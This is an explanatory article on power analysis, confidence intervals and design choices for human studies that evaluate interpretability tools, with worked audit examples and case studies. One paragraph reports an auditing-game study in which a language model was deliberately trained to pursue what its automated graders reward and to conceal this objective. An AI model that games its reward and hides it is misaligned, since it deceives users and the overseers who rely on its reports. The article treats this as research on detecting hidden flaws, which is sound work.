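# Statistical power and equivalence testing in human evaluations of interpretability methods

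## What do human evaluations of interpretability measure?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what AI models have learned and why they behave as they do. An interpretability method takes a model, or one of its outputs, and produces something a person can read, such as a list of the words that most influenced a decision or a description of what one part of the network responds to. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand. By that definition, whether a method works depends partly on the people who use it. Researchers therefore run human evaluations, or user studies, in which people use or judge a method's output while the researchers record their performance or ratings.

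Most of these experiments measure the difference between conditions, or arms, such as "with explanation" and "without explanation". The statistical question is whether that difference comes from the method or from chance in who took part. Many of the studies are small, so chance alone can produce a large difference.

### What people claim for a method

The most common claim is that a method helps people predict the model. The matching task is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and predicts what the model will output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a careful version with 32 trained undergraduates. Each student studied 16 examples of a classifier's behaviour, predicted its output on new inputs, went back to the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted the same new inputs again. The explanations never covered the test inputs,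 so they could not give the answers away. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases on which the model was right and wrong, so that a student who simply guessed the true label would gain nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the quantity of interest as a subtraction:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

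Counterfactual simulation, a variant, has two meanings. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask people what they would have to change in an input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal show people an input, the model's output and an explanation, then ask what the model will do with an edited version of the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the second meaning, which is easier to score.

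A more ambitious claim is that people make better decisions with the method's help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people judge from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. People got 46% right working alone, 68% with an AI recommendation, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. Comparing the explained AI only with people working alone would show a 28-point gain, but 22 of those points come from the recommendation and only 6 from the explanation.

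People also use explanations to catch a model's mistakes. Overall accuracy can be a poor measure of how well they do this, because a person who accepts every recommendation will score well whenever the model is accurate, without catching any of its mistakes.

The most important claim for safety is that a method helps people find a flaw that the model conceals. Researchers test this with an auditing game, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and other people try to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed its automated graders would reward, even where users would not want it, and to conceal this. Of the four teams that investigated, two could use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, each meant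 to represent one recognisable concept. A third team had the same access to the model and its training data but agreed not to use SAEs, and the fourth could only query the model. All but the fourth team found the hidden objective.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations by how closely they resemble real use. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher picks a formal proxy for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses, and shows that a method scores well on it. This is cheap, but it assumes that earlier work has shown the proxy matters to people. Human-grounded evaluation has people do simplified tasks, such as forward simulation or choosing the better of two explanations. Lay participants can do these tasks, so larger samples are affordable. Application-grounded evaluation has the intended users do the intended task, such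 as doctors making diagnoses. It provides the most direct evidence, but it is the most expensive, and experts are scarce.

The cheaper levels are useful only if their results carry over to the real task, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Buçinca and colleagues ran their meal experiment twice, first asking people to predict the AI's decision and then asking for their own decisions. They compared explanations that showed photographs of similar meals with explanations that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. On the prediction task, people scored 64% with either style. On the real task, the two styles again produced similar results overall, but when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the prediction task forces people to study the explanations, while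 people making their own decisions can skim them.

Auditing games are hard to place in this scheme because the auditors may be experts doing something close to their real job but the flaw is artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on implanted behaviours can vary with how the developers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

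### Performance and ratings

Many studies ask people what they think of an explanation, either as well as measuring their performance or instead of it. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly distinguish perceived understanding from actual understanding. A questionnaire can record perceived understanding with items like "I can predict how the model will behave", but measuring actual understanding requires a test. They recommend measuring both, because the gap between them shows whether people are over- or underconfident.

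What people report about explanations often differs from how well they perform with them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tended to raise people's own sense of understanding, while the effects on measured understanding were mixed. In the real version of the meal task, 63% of participants preferred the AI with ingredient lists, even though they missed more of its errors with that style.

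Professionals can also report more confidence when given explanations without making significantly better decisions. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, had three fraud analysts review online purchases using a model's risk score, with or without an explanation of the score. The analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with added explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input to show which features pushed the output. None of the explanations significantly reduced the revenue lost to wrong decisions, and taken together they made the analysts slower.

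Subjective ratings show whether people will want to use a tool, but they cannot replace measures of performance. Some studies collect only ratings, such as the user study in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which used short sessions to evaluate an interface for inspecting language models. A rise in trust is especially hard to interpret, because trusting a bad model more is harmful.

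### The statistics on a small example

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new tool helps people audit a model. They plant a flaw in the model and ask people to find it, half with the tool and half without. A judge who does not know who had the tool scores each person's report from 0 (no trace of the flaw) to 100 (found and fully explained). People differ a lot at this work, so suppose the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 20 points in each group. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within 20 points of their group's average.

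With 20 people in each arm, the average score is 56 with the tool and 50 without, a difference of 6 points. Cohen's d is this difference divided by the standard deviation of 20 points, 6 / 20 = 0.3, which allows comparison with studies that used another scale.

How much could luck do? The standard error, the typical distance between the difference a study observes and the true one, is

20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 6.3 points.

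So the observed difference is about as large as the ordinary wobble. The p-value puts a number on this. It is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the tool in truth did nothing. Here p is about .35. By convention researchers call a result significant when p is below .05, so this one is not significant. (A p-value of .35 does *not* mean a 35% chance that the tool is useless. The calculation assumes from the start that it is.)

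The 95% confidence interval is more informative. It contains every difference that a test at the .05 level would not reject, and over many repeated studies 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. Here it runs from about −7 to +19 points, so the tool might lower people's scores slightly or raise them by nearly a standard deviation.

Compare this with two larger studies of the same kind:

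| People per arm | Mean difference | p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | .35 | −6.8 to 18.8 |
| 200 | 6 | .003 | 2.1 to 9.9 |
| 200 | 0.5 | .80 | −3.4 to 4.4 |

The first two rows have the same observed benefit, but only the larger study's result is significant, because it had more people. The small study and the last one both found "no significant difference", but the last study rules out any benefit above about 4 points, while the small one rules out almost nothing of interest. A p-value above .05 is consistent with a tool that does nothing and with a useful tool in a study too small to show it. The confidence interval can distinguish these cases, and equivalence tests formalize this use of it.

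Real results too often look like the first row. When Hase and Bansal tested LIME on forward simulation, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points (± 9.05, p = .197), so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of almost 15. They acknowledge that some of the methods they tested may help even though their study didn't measure the effect precisely.

In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people designed a chatbot, some of them with a display of what the model's internal activity predicted about its personality. The paper reports that the display raised trust but "did not change design iteration patterns", meaning how often people revised their instructions to the chatbot. Each arm had about 40 people. Even if both arms had made the same average number of revisions, the confidence interval for the difference would have extended roughly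 0.45 standard deviations either side of zero, which is 9 points on the 100-point audit scale. The comparison therefore supports only the weaker claim that the study did not detect a change.

### Two kinds of error and what they cost

A false positive is a significant result for a method that has no effect. At the .05 threshold, 5% of tests on useless methods are expected to give false positives, so a study that runs more of these tests should expect more false positives. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, grouping the same responses once by data type and once by task type, and two have p-values below .05. If none of their five methods worked, about one comparison would be expected to fall below .05 by chance.

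A false negative is a non-significant result for a method that does help. Its rate depends on the number of people, the spread of their scores and the size of the true effect, so no convention fixes it automatically. Statistical power is the probability of avoiding a false negative for an effect of a stated size. Power can be very low in a small study.

Either mistake wastes some money when the product is ordinary, but is more serious when it is a safety tool. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that safety calls for interpretability because nobody can list, let alone test, every situation in which a complex system might fail. People will therefore rely on the tool in the situations that other checks don't cover. If a false positive leads auditors to trust a useless tool, they may pass a flawed model with more confidence than they would have had without it. Barez and colleagues count such false confidence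 among the main risks of interpretability for safety, along with the diversion of resources from other methods. If the tool works but a small study fails to detect this, developers may drop it, and flaws that it would have exposed stay in the model.

The auditing game of Marks and colleagues shows how easily both errors can affect a real decision. The two teams with SAEs needed 1.5 and 31 researcher-hours to make the crucial discovery, and the team with the same access but no SAEs needed 10. Someone could cite the 1.5 hours as evidence for SAEs or the 31 hours as evidence against them. Marks and colleagues say that having four teams of different sizes and backgrounds makes it difficult to draw confident conclusions about which techniques work better.

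## How many participants does a comparison need?

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can calculate a study's power, which is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. This calculation, called power analysis, relates power to the number of participants, the effect size and the significance threshold. Fixing any three of these four quantities determines the fourth.

### Two independent groups

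The standard deviation in the audit experiment is 20 points, so if the tool truly adds 10 points, d = 0.5. How large must each group be for an 80% chance of a significant result?

The observed difference will vary from study to study around the true 10 points, with a standard error of 20 × √(2/n) for groups of n people. It counts as significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would fall short of that line by chance, and power would be 50%. For 80% of studies to pass the line, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, since 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Power is therefore 80% when the true effect is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero, a rule that Gelman and Carlin (2014) also give in *Beyond Power Calculations*.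 Solving for n gives

n per group = 2 × [z(α/2) + z(power)]² / d²

where z(α/2) is 1.96 for the usual .05 threshold and z(power) is 0.84 for 80% power. For d = 0.5 this comes to 2 × 2.8² / 0.25 ≈ 63 people per group, or 64 after a small correction, because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the data. A true benefit of 4 points (d = 0.2) takes 394 per group. (A handy shortcut for 80% power is 16/d².) The effect size enters as a square, so halving the effect quadruples the number of people. Less noisy measurement helps in the same way: if a better scoring guide brought the standard deviation down from 20 points to 15, then 37 people per group would be enough to detect the 10-point benefit.

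The 80% power target is only a convention. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, traces it to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who considered a false positive about four times as serious as a false negative and so set their rates at 5% and 20%. Cohen hoped researchers would ignore the 80% target whenever they had reason to choose a better one. People who evaluate safety tools may well have such a reason, because false negatives are also serious for them. Raising power to 90% takes about 85 people per group instead of 64.

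If researchers can't recruit more people, they can raise power by accepting more false positives. In one of Lakens's examples, with 50 people per group and d = 0.5, power is 70% at the .05 threshold, and raising the threshold to .149 brings both the false-positive and false-negative rates to about 15%. A one-sided test for a benefit needs fewer people (about 51 per group in the audit example), but it can't show that a tool makes auditors perform worse. A study meant to show that a tool makes *no* worthwhile difference needs its own calculation and usually slightly more people, as Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*.

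The budget or the supply of experts often determines the number of participants. It is then useful to calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the design would detect with 80% power. With 30 people per group, the standard error is 5.2 points and the minimum detectable effect is 14.7 points, or d = 0.74. A study of this size would detect a true 10-point benefit slightly less than half the time.

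| People per group | Power if the tool adds 10 points | Power if it adds 4 points | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Smallest significant observed difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 9% | 18.2 | 12.8 |
| 30 | 48% | 12% | 14.7 | 10.3 |
| 64 | 80% | 20% | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 94% | 29% | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 394 | over 99% | 80% | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The last column is the critical effect size, which *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends reporting when nobody planned the sample size in advance. With 30 people per group, even a study that observed a benefit of exactly 10 points would not be significant. (Lakens calls this quantity the "minimal statistically detectable effect", which is easy to confuse with the minimum detectable effect. The critical value refers to the difference a study observes, the minimum detectable effect to the true one.)

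Many audits record only whether someone found the flaw. The variance of a yes/no outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so the planner needs two success rates instead of a standard deviation:

n per group = [z(α/2) + z(power)]² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 50% of people find the flaw without the tool and 75% find it with the tool, the study needs 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.1875) / 0.0625 ≈ 55 people per group. A slightly different version of the test, common in software, gives 58. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% takes about 385 per group. With 30 per group, the study has 80% power only if the tool raises the success rate from 50% to at least about 83%.

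Reducing a score to yes or no also discards information. Suppose the average score without the tool is 50 and the researchers count every score above 50 as a success. The 10-point benefit then becomes a rise in the success rate from 50% to 69%, which takes about 100 people per group to detect instead of 64.

### When each person works in both conditions

People differ a lot in skill, and in a comparison of separate groups all of that variation is noise. If each person works both with and without the tool, the researchers can subtract one score from the other, and much of the person's general skill cancels out. How much depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's two scores. Lakens gives the relation

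N(within) = N(between) × (1 − ρ) / 2

where both numbers are totals. The division by two reflects the fact that everyone supplies two scores. The 10-point benefit takes 128 people in separate groups. If everyone serves in both conditions it takes about 64 people when ρ = 0, 34 when ρ = 0.5 and roughly 20 when ρ = 0.7.

Many mistakes arise because power in within-participant designs depends on a different effect size, d_z. This is the average difference divided by the standard deviation *of the differences*, whereas the ordinary d divides by the standard deviation of the scores. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) gives the conversion d_z = d / √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, so the two are equal only when ρ = 0.5. For an effect of 0.4, a popular calculator recommends 52 people if the correlation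 is 0.5 but only 8 if it is 0.95. The 8 is correct if 0.4 is an ordinary d. If 0.4 is already a d_z, the calculation counts the correlation twice, and the study needs 52 people.

Auditing is hard to study by testing each person both with and without the tool. Someone who has found a flaw can't search for it afresh, so researchers need two models with different flaws of similar difficulty, and they have to vary which model comes first and which one people audit with the tool. People also improve with practice and get tired. Standard calculators leave out these effects, which is one reason Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues (2020) built *Argus*, a program for planning experiments on human-computer interaction that simulates them. Carry-over is another problem, because a person who has used the tool may keep looking in the places where it found things. Forward simulation suits this design better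 because researchers can supply plenty of fresh inputs, but the order still matters. Hase and Bansal's students always made their predictions without explanations first, so their gains may include the benefit of a second look at the same examples.

### Several conditions and interactions

Each extra condition requires another full group of participants and adds comparisons, each of which could produce a false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the .05 threshold by the number of comparisons. With three conditions (no tool, tool A, tool B) and all three pairs compared, the threshold falls to .0167, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 85 people per group. The total is about twice that of the two-group study.

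Calculators can mislead here because many of them give the power of an overall test for any difference among the groups, not the power to detect the full pattern of differences. Brysbaert used one for three groups in which the two extremes differ by d = 0.4, and the result was 82 people per group. In simulations with that sample size, the overall test was significant 75% of the time, but the full pattern appeared in only 49% of studies. Detecting the pattern reliably took 145 people per group if the third condition was really the same as one of the others, and 580 per group if it was midway between them.

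Some claims about interpretability methods are about interactions, in which one effect depends on something else. A tool might help novices more than experts, or an explanation might help only when the model is wrong. The estimate is a difference between two differences, so it includes chance variation from four averages instead of two. Detecting a benefit that is 10 points larger for novices than for experts takes about 126 people in each of four groups, or just over 500 in total, compared with 128 in total for detecting a 10-point difference between two groups.

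An interaction is often smaller than the effect it modifies. If the tool adds 10 points for novices and 5 for experts, the interaction is 5 points, and detecting it takes about 2,000 people. Having everyone work both with and without the tool greatly reduces these numbers. *Familiarity influences on proactive interference in verbal memory*, a memory study, cites Brysbaert's totals for such mixed designs, which are 130 people for an interaction of d = 0.5 and 200 for d = 0.4.

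Researchers sometimes skip the interaction test and report that the benefit was significant for novices but not for experts. This doesn't show that the tool helps novices more, because the benefit might be 8 points for novices (p = .04) and 7 points for experts (p = .07).

### Where should the assumed effect come from?

The formulas require an effect size, but nobody knows the true effect before the study. Lakens recommends using the smallest effect of interest. Researchers then don't have to guess the true effect, and they know how often they would miss an effect large enough to matter. Gelman and Carlin object that such an effect may be much larger than any that is likely to exist. If a difference must reach 5 percentage points to be important, but earlier research suggests that it is below 0.3 points, they see no point in calculating power for a 5-point difference.

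Lakens's advice seems better for choosing a sample size, since missing an effect too small to matter does little harm. Gelman and Carlin's point becomes important after a study finds a significant result, because how much to trust the estimate depends on how large the true effect could plausibly be.

Many researchers instead run a small pilot study and plan for the effect it shows. Brysbaert calls pilots "next to worthless" for this purpose. Among studies comparing the vocabulary of older and younger adults, those with about 20 participants gave values of d from −1.5 to 2.5. An audit pilot with 10 people per group has a standard error of 8.9 points, so if the true benefit is 6 points, the pilot could easily show 15. Planning for 15 points gives a main study with 29 people per group, which has only a 20% chance of detecting the true 6. Had the pilot shown 1 point, the researchers would probably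 have dropped the idea, so main studies tend to follow pilots that overestimated the effect by chance. Pilots are still useful for finding out whether people understand the task.

Published effects are biased in the same direction, because significant results are easier to publish. Lakens works through a published result from a study with 45 people across three conditions. If the published effect is accurate, 17 people per condition would be enough for 80% power. A correction that assumes journals publish only significant results raises that number to 73. Brysbaert cites a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments and found an average d of 0.15, against 0.6 in the originals. By the formula, detecting an effect of 0.6 takes 45 people per group, while detecting one of 0.15 takes about 700.

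Researchers who have no better estimate of the effect size could use a conventional value. Cohen's "medium" effect of d = 0.5 is the default in G*Power, a widely used power calculator, and Brysbaert proposes 0.4 for psychology, but neither number comes from studies of interpretability tools. Lakens rejects any such default because effects vary widely between research questions. It is safer to calculate power for several effects, from the most optimistic down to the smallest worthwhile one, as Wang and colleagues suggest for fields with few replications. Researchers who are still very unsure of the effect size can use a sequential design, in which they analyse the data at planned points and stop early if the answer is clear. They use stricter thresholds in these analyses to control false positives.

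### Exaggerated and wrong-signed results

Low power hides real effects and also distorts the results that turn out significant. Suppose the tool truly adds 4 points, and 1,000 research groups each run the audit study with 20 people per arm. The standard error is 6.3 points, so an observed difference has to exceed about 12.8 points to be significant. About 905 groups get no significant result. About 90 report that the tool helps, with an average benefit of around 15 points, nearly four times the true effect. The remaining 5 or so report that it makes auditors worse. Anyone who reads only the significant results will badly misjudge the tool, even though every group analysed its data correctly.

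Gelman and Carlin call the exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error and the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. In this example, significant results exaggerate the true effect by a factor of about 3.8 on average, and about 5% of them have the wrong sign. Larger samples reduce both errors. With 64 people per arm, the average significant estimate would be about 9 points, and with 394 it would be about 4.5.

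Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle (p = .035). From those numbers they calculate a standard error of 8.1 points. Voting intentions move very little during a campaign, so they take 2 points as the largest plausible difference. If the true difference were 2 points, the survey would have had 6% power, 24% of significant results from such surveys would have the wrong sign, and significant estimates would on average overstate the size of the difference by a factor of 9.7. They warn against the common idea that a significant result is especially impressive when it comes from a small study.

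*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* accepts that these concepts are useful for teaching, but argues that researchers should test against a minimum effect instead of zero, and report critical effect sizes or bias-corrected estimates. The critical effect size is practical because researchers can calculate it without guessing the true effect. With 20 people per arm, every significant estimate is at least 12.8 points, and a reader can judge whether the tool is likely to have an effect that large.

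### Power calculated after the fact

When a result isn't significant, reviewers sometimes ask for the study's power, calculated as if the observed effect were the true one. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that the p-value determines this "observed power", so reporting it adds no information. In ordinary comparisons of two averages, p = .05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and a higher p-value always means a lower observed power.

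Judging null results by their observed power can make weaker evidence of no effect look stronger. The two non-significant audit studies from the previous section, with 20 and 200 people per arm, have observed power of about 15% and 6%, respectively. Only the larger study rules out a sizeable benefit, but people who take higher observed power to mean stronger evidence of no effect would have to find the smaller study more convincing. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

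It is also a mistake to conclude from a non-significant result that the true benefit must be smaller than the minimum detectable effect. With 20 people per arm, the minimum detectable effect is 18.2 points, but the confidence interval of the small study extends to 18.8 points, so its data do not rule out a benefit of 18.2. The minimum detectable effect measures how sensitive the design was. To find out which effects the data exclude, researchers need the confidence interval or an equivalence test.

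Researchers can still legitimately calculate a finished study's power for an effect size chosen without looking at its results. Groß (2020) did this in *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, using the studies' reported sample sizes to calculate their power for standard small, medium and large effects. Replication Index (2016), in *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey*, points out that Hoenig and Heisey were writing about the observed power of a single test, and agrees that observed power is often uninformative in that case.

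### Power analysis by simulation

The formulas assume simple designs and roughly bell-shaped scores. Real audit scores may pile up at 0 because many people find nothing, and some participants may give up halfway. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend simulating the planned study instead:

1. Write a program that generates fake data like the data the study will produce, with a chosen number of people and an assumed true effect.
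2. Generate one dataset, run the planned statistical test on it, and save the estimate and the p-value.
3. Repeat step 2 several thousand times.
4. Count the runs that are significant in the right direction. Their share of all runs is the power.
5. Among the significant runs, the share with the wrong sign is the Type S error rate, and the average size of the estimate divided by the true effect is the Type M error.

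In Card and colleagues' simplest example, researchers ask people which of two chatbots they prefer, and 65% of the population prefers the second. The program simulates each participant's answer by tossing a weighted coin. Over 80% of the simulated studies with 100 participants give a significant result, compared with only about 30% of those with 25 participants.

To plan a more complicated study, researchers mostly change step 1. They can give a third of the fake auditors a score of 0, make some drop out, or let each person's two scores correlate. The answer depends on these assumptions, so it helps to run the simulation with several effect sizes and amounts of spread. If each participant judges many items, the fake data should also vary between participants and between items, because a simulation that treats all participants as identical can overestimate power.

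## Can many judgments from a few experts replace more people?

Experts are scarce, so researchers who need them often recruit three or four and ask each for hundreds of judgments. The extra judgments average out chance differences in the cases each expert saw, but they don't show how a different expert would have done.

### Repeated judgments from the same people

Suppose three analysts make 500 judgments with a tool and three others make 500 without it. One person's judgments resemble each other, because a cautious analyst tends to be cautious in every case, but a standard test would treat the judgments as 500 independent observations per arm. The intraclass correlation (ρ) measures this resemblance as the share of total variance that comes from stable differences between people.

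If a single judgment has variance σ², the average of m judgments by one person has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. With independent judgments it would be σ²/m. Dividing one by the other gives

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

which is the factor by which repetition inflates the variance. Here each person makes about 167 judgments, so even a small ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of 9.3, and the 500 judgments are worth about 54 independent ones. More judgments would add almost nothing, because the effective number can never exceed the number of people divided by ρ, which is 60. With ρ = 0.2 the ceiling is 15.

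Researchers who ignore the design effect get standard errors that are too small, in this case by a factor of √9.3 ≈ 3. Even if the tool had no effect, more than half of such studies would yield a statistically significant difference at the .05 threshold.

Having each person make a few judgments is often worthwhile. Suppose each of 20 people in an arm of the audit experiment audits five models instead of one. If ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 100 audits provide about as much information as 45 independent ones. That is more than twice the 20 independent audits the same people would provide by auditing one model each.

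### When every expert works in every condition

With so few experts, researchers usually have each of them work both with and without the tool, so that general skill cancels out. What doesn't cancel is that the tool may help some experts more than others. If k experts each make m judgments per condition, the standard error of the average benefit is

√(τ²/k + 2σ²/(km))

where τ is the standard deviation of the experts' individual benefits and σ is now the noise in a single judgment by one expert. More judgments shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first alone, so the standard error can't fall below τ/√k.

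Suppose three experts judge so many cases that we know each one's benefit exactly: 12, 7 and 2 points. The average is 7 points and the standard deviation is 5, so the standard error is 5/√3 ≈ 2.9. The 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors either way, instead of the usual 1.96, because three values estimate the spread very poorly (the true τ could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 31 points). The interval is therefore 7 ± 12.4, or about −5 to +19 points. Although all three experts gained, the study cannot rule out an average loss among experts in general. With this spread, three experts and unlimited cases give 80% power only if the true average benefit is about 16 points or more.

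The table shows the approximate half-width of the 95% interval when τ is 5 points and each judgment has 20 points of noise:

| Experts | 10 judgments per condition each | 50 judgments per condition each | Unlimited judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±25.5 | ±15.9 | ±12.4 |
| 5 | ±12.7 | ±7.9 | ±6.2 |
| 10 | ±7.3 | ±4.6 | ±3.6 |
| 20 | ±4.8 | ±3.0 | ±2.3 |

Ten experts with 10 judgments each are much more informative than three with 50 each, although they make fewer judgments in total.

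More judgments per person can make up for having fewer people when people respond similarly. *How Many Participants?*, an article on reaction-time studies, cites an analysis of a large attention effect in which either 20 people with 10 trials each or 8 people with 50 trials each gave adequate power. How analysts use an explanation probably varies more from person to person than a basic attention effect does. Three analysts are too few to check this, so planning on a small τ would be risky.

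### Items vary too

The cases, or items, are also a sample. A tool may work well on the 20 models that a team happened to build for its audits and badly on others. If every person works on the same 20 items, recruiting more people can't remove the uncertainty about how the tool would do on other items, for the same reason that more items can't make up for having only three experts.

Researchers who ignore variation among test items commit the fixed-effect fallacy, which the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) illustrates it with experimenters who compare people's responses to nouns and verbs. Each tests many people on a few words and gets a significant result, but the result may hold only for those words. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) notes that the false-positive rate can approach 100%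 as the number of participants grows, because the analysis measures a peculiarity of the chosen items more and more precisely.

When every person judges every item, people and items are crossed. The usual analysis for crossed data is a mixed-effects model, which estimates several sources of variation at once. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out such models for many designs. For a forward-simulation study, the model would be roughly

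score = overall average + effect of the explanation + this person's general skill + this person's extra benefit + this item's difficulty + this item's extra benefit + noise

The effect of the explanation is a fixed effect, a single number the researchers want to know. The terms for people and items are random effects. The model treats them as draws from a wider population and estimates their spread. Skill and difficulty are random intercepts. The extra benefits are random slopes, and they matter most here because a model with only intercepts assumes that the explanation helps everyone equally. To estimate the slopes separately from noise, researchers need several observations from each person in each condition.

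The simulations recommended in the previous section need a value for each of these terms. Card and colleagues used seven numbers to simulate ratings of machine-written text: a baseline, an effect, a residual variance, two variances for raters and two for items. Published papers rarely report such variances, so Card and colleagues estimated them from a few large public datasets. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people and 40 items. Three people judging 533 items each would produce almost the same total but would not give the same power.

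Researchers can also treat the experts or the items as fixed, which narrows the interval but limits the claim to those experts or those items. Radiologists have studied this problem in detail because they often compare two kinds of scan with a handful of doctors. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes a plan for such a comparison, based on data from five radiologists who had read two types of MRI scan from 114 patients. The outcome was the probability that a radiologist rates a random diseased patient as more suspicious than a random healthy one, and the goal was 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 between the scan types.

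With five radiologists, the study needs 126 patients for a conclusion about only those five, and 213 for one that generalises to other radiologists and patients. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients are not enough to generalise this broadly. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for generalising to others. With fewer, they recommend treating the readers as fixed, which limits the conclusion to those readers.

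Whether observers are treated as fixed or random can change the results. In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, five observers rated image quality, and the researchers treated them as fixed because there were so few. When they reran the analysis treating observers as random, the intervals widened, and two of the differences between the new method and the standard one at full dose were no longer significant.

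### Two studies with the same fraud analysts

Two studies of professional fraud analysts show how much these choices matter. Both used online purchases from 2019 to test explanations of a random forest, a model built from many decision trees. The technology is now dated, but few studies have tested explanations with professionals doing their real task.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three analysts to approve or decline purchases that were hard for a fraud-detection model to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction data (200 purchases), then the data and the model's risk score (another 200), and finally the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (300 for each method). Each explanation listed the six features that had most influenced the score. Half of the purchases were fraudulent. Jesus and colleagues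 used a significance threshold of .10 and planned the last stage to detect a difference of 15 percentage points with 90% power.

The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone, 51% with the score added, and 57–60% with an explanation as well. According to the paper's abstract, the explanations improved accuracy over the score alone, but none of these gains was significant. Decisions took 60 seconds on average with the data alone, 45 with the score and 43–50 with explanations.

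Amarasinghe and colleagues brought back the same three analysts and changed several things at once. They kept fraud at its real rate of 15%, used 500 purchases per arm, and let analysts escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they could at work. They also added two placebo arms, one in which the "explanation" listed random features and one in which it listed irrelevant features, such as the last digits of an internet address.

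They also replaced accuracy as the main outcome with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, so lower is better. In this measure, approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, and declining a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value, which includes the risk of losing the customer.

The table gives the results of both studies. Its third column reweights the 2021 accuracies to a 15% fraud rate, assuming analysts would still have caught the same share of frauds and wrongly declined the same share of legitimate purchases.

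| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues (half fraud) | The same, reweighted to 15% fraud | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues (15% fraud) | Dollar regret, Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% | 10.0% |
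| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% |

The explanations in the later study did not significantly reduce regret, nor did they significantly change accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. The placebos did about as well. SHAP slowed each decision by about 16 seconds, and TreeInterpreter by about 14.

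Amarasinghe and colleagues, whose study reversed the earlier conclusion, emphasise its realistic fraud rate and money-based outcome. They also write that Jesus and colleagues had attributed a statistically significant accuracy gain to the explanations, which the earlier paper did not report. Part of the reversal therefore comes from how they described the earlier result. The money-based outcome can't explain the rest, since the gain also vanished on plain accuracy. The fraud rate doesn't seem to explain it either, because reweighting leaves the explanations 6 to 8 points ahead of the score alone.

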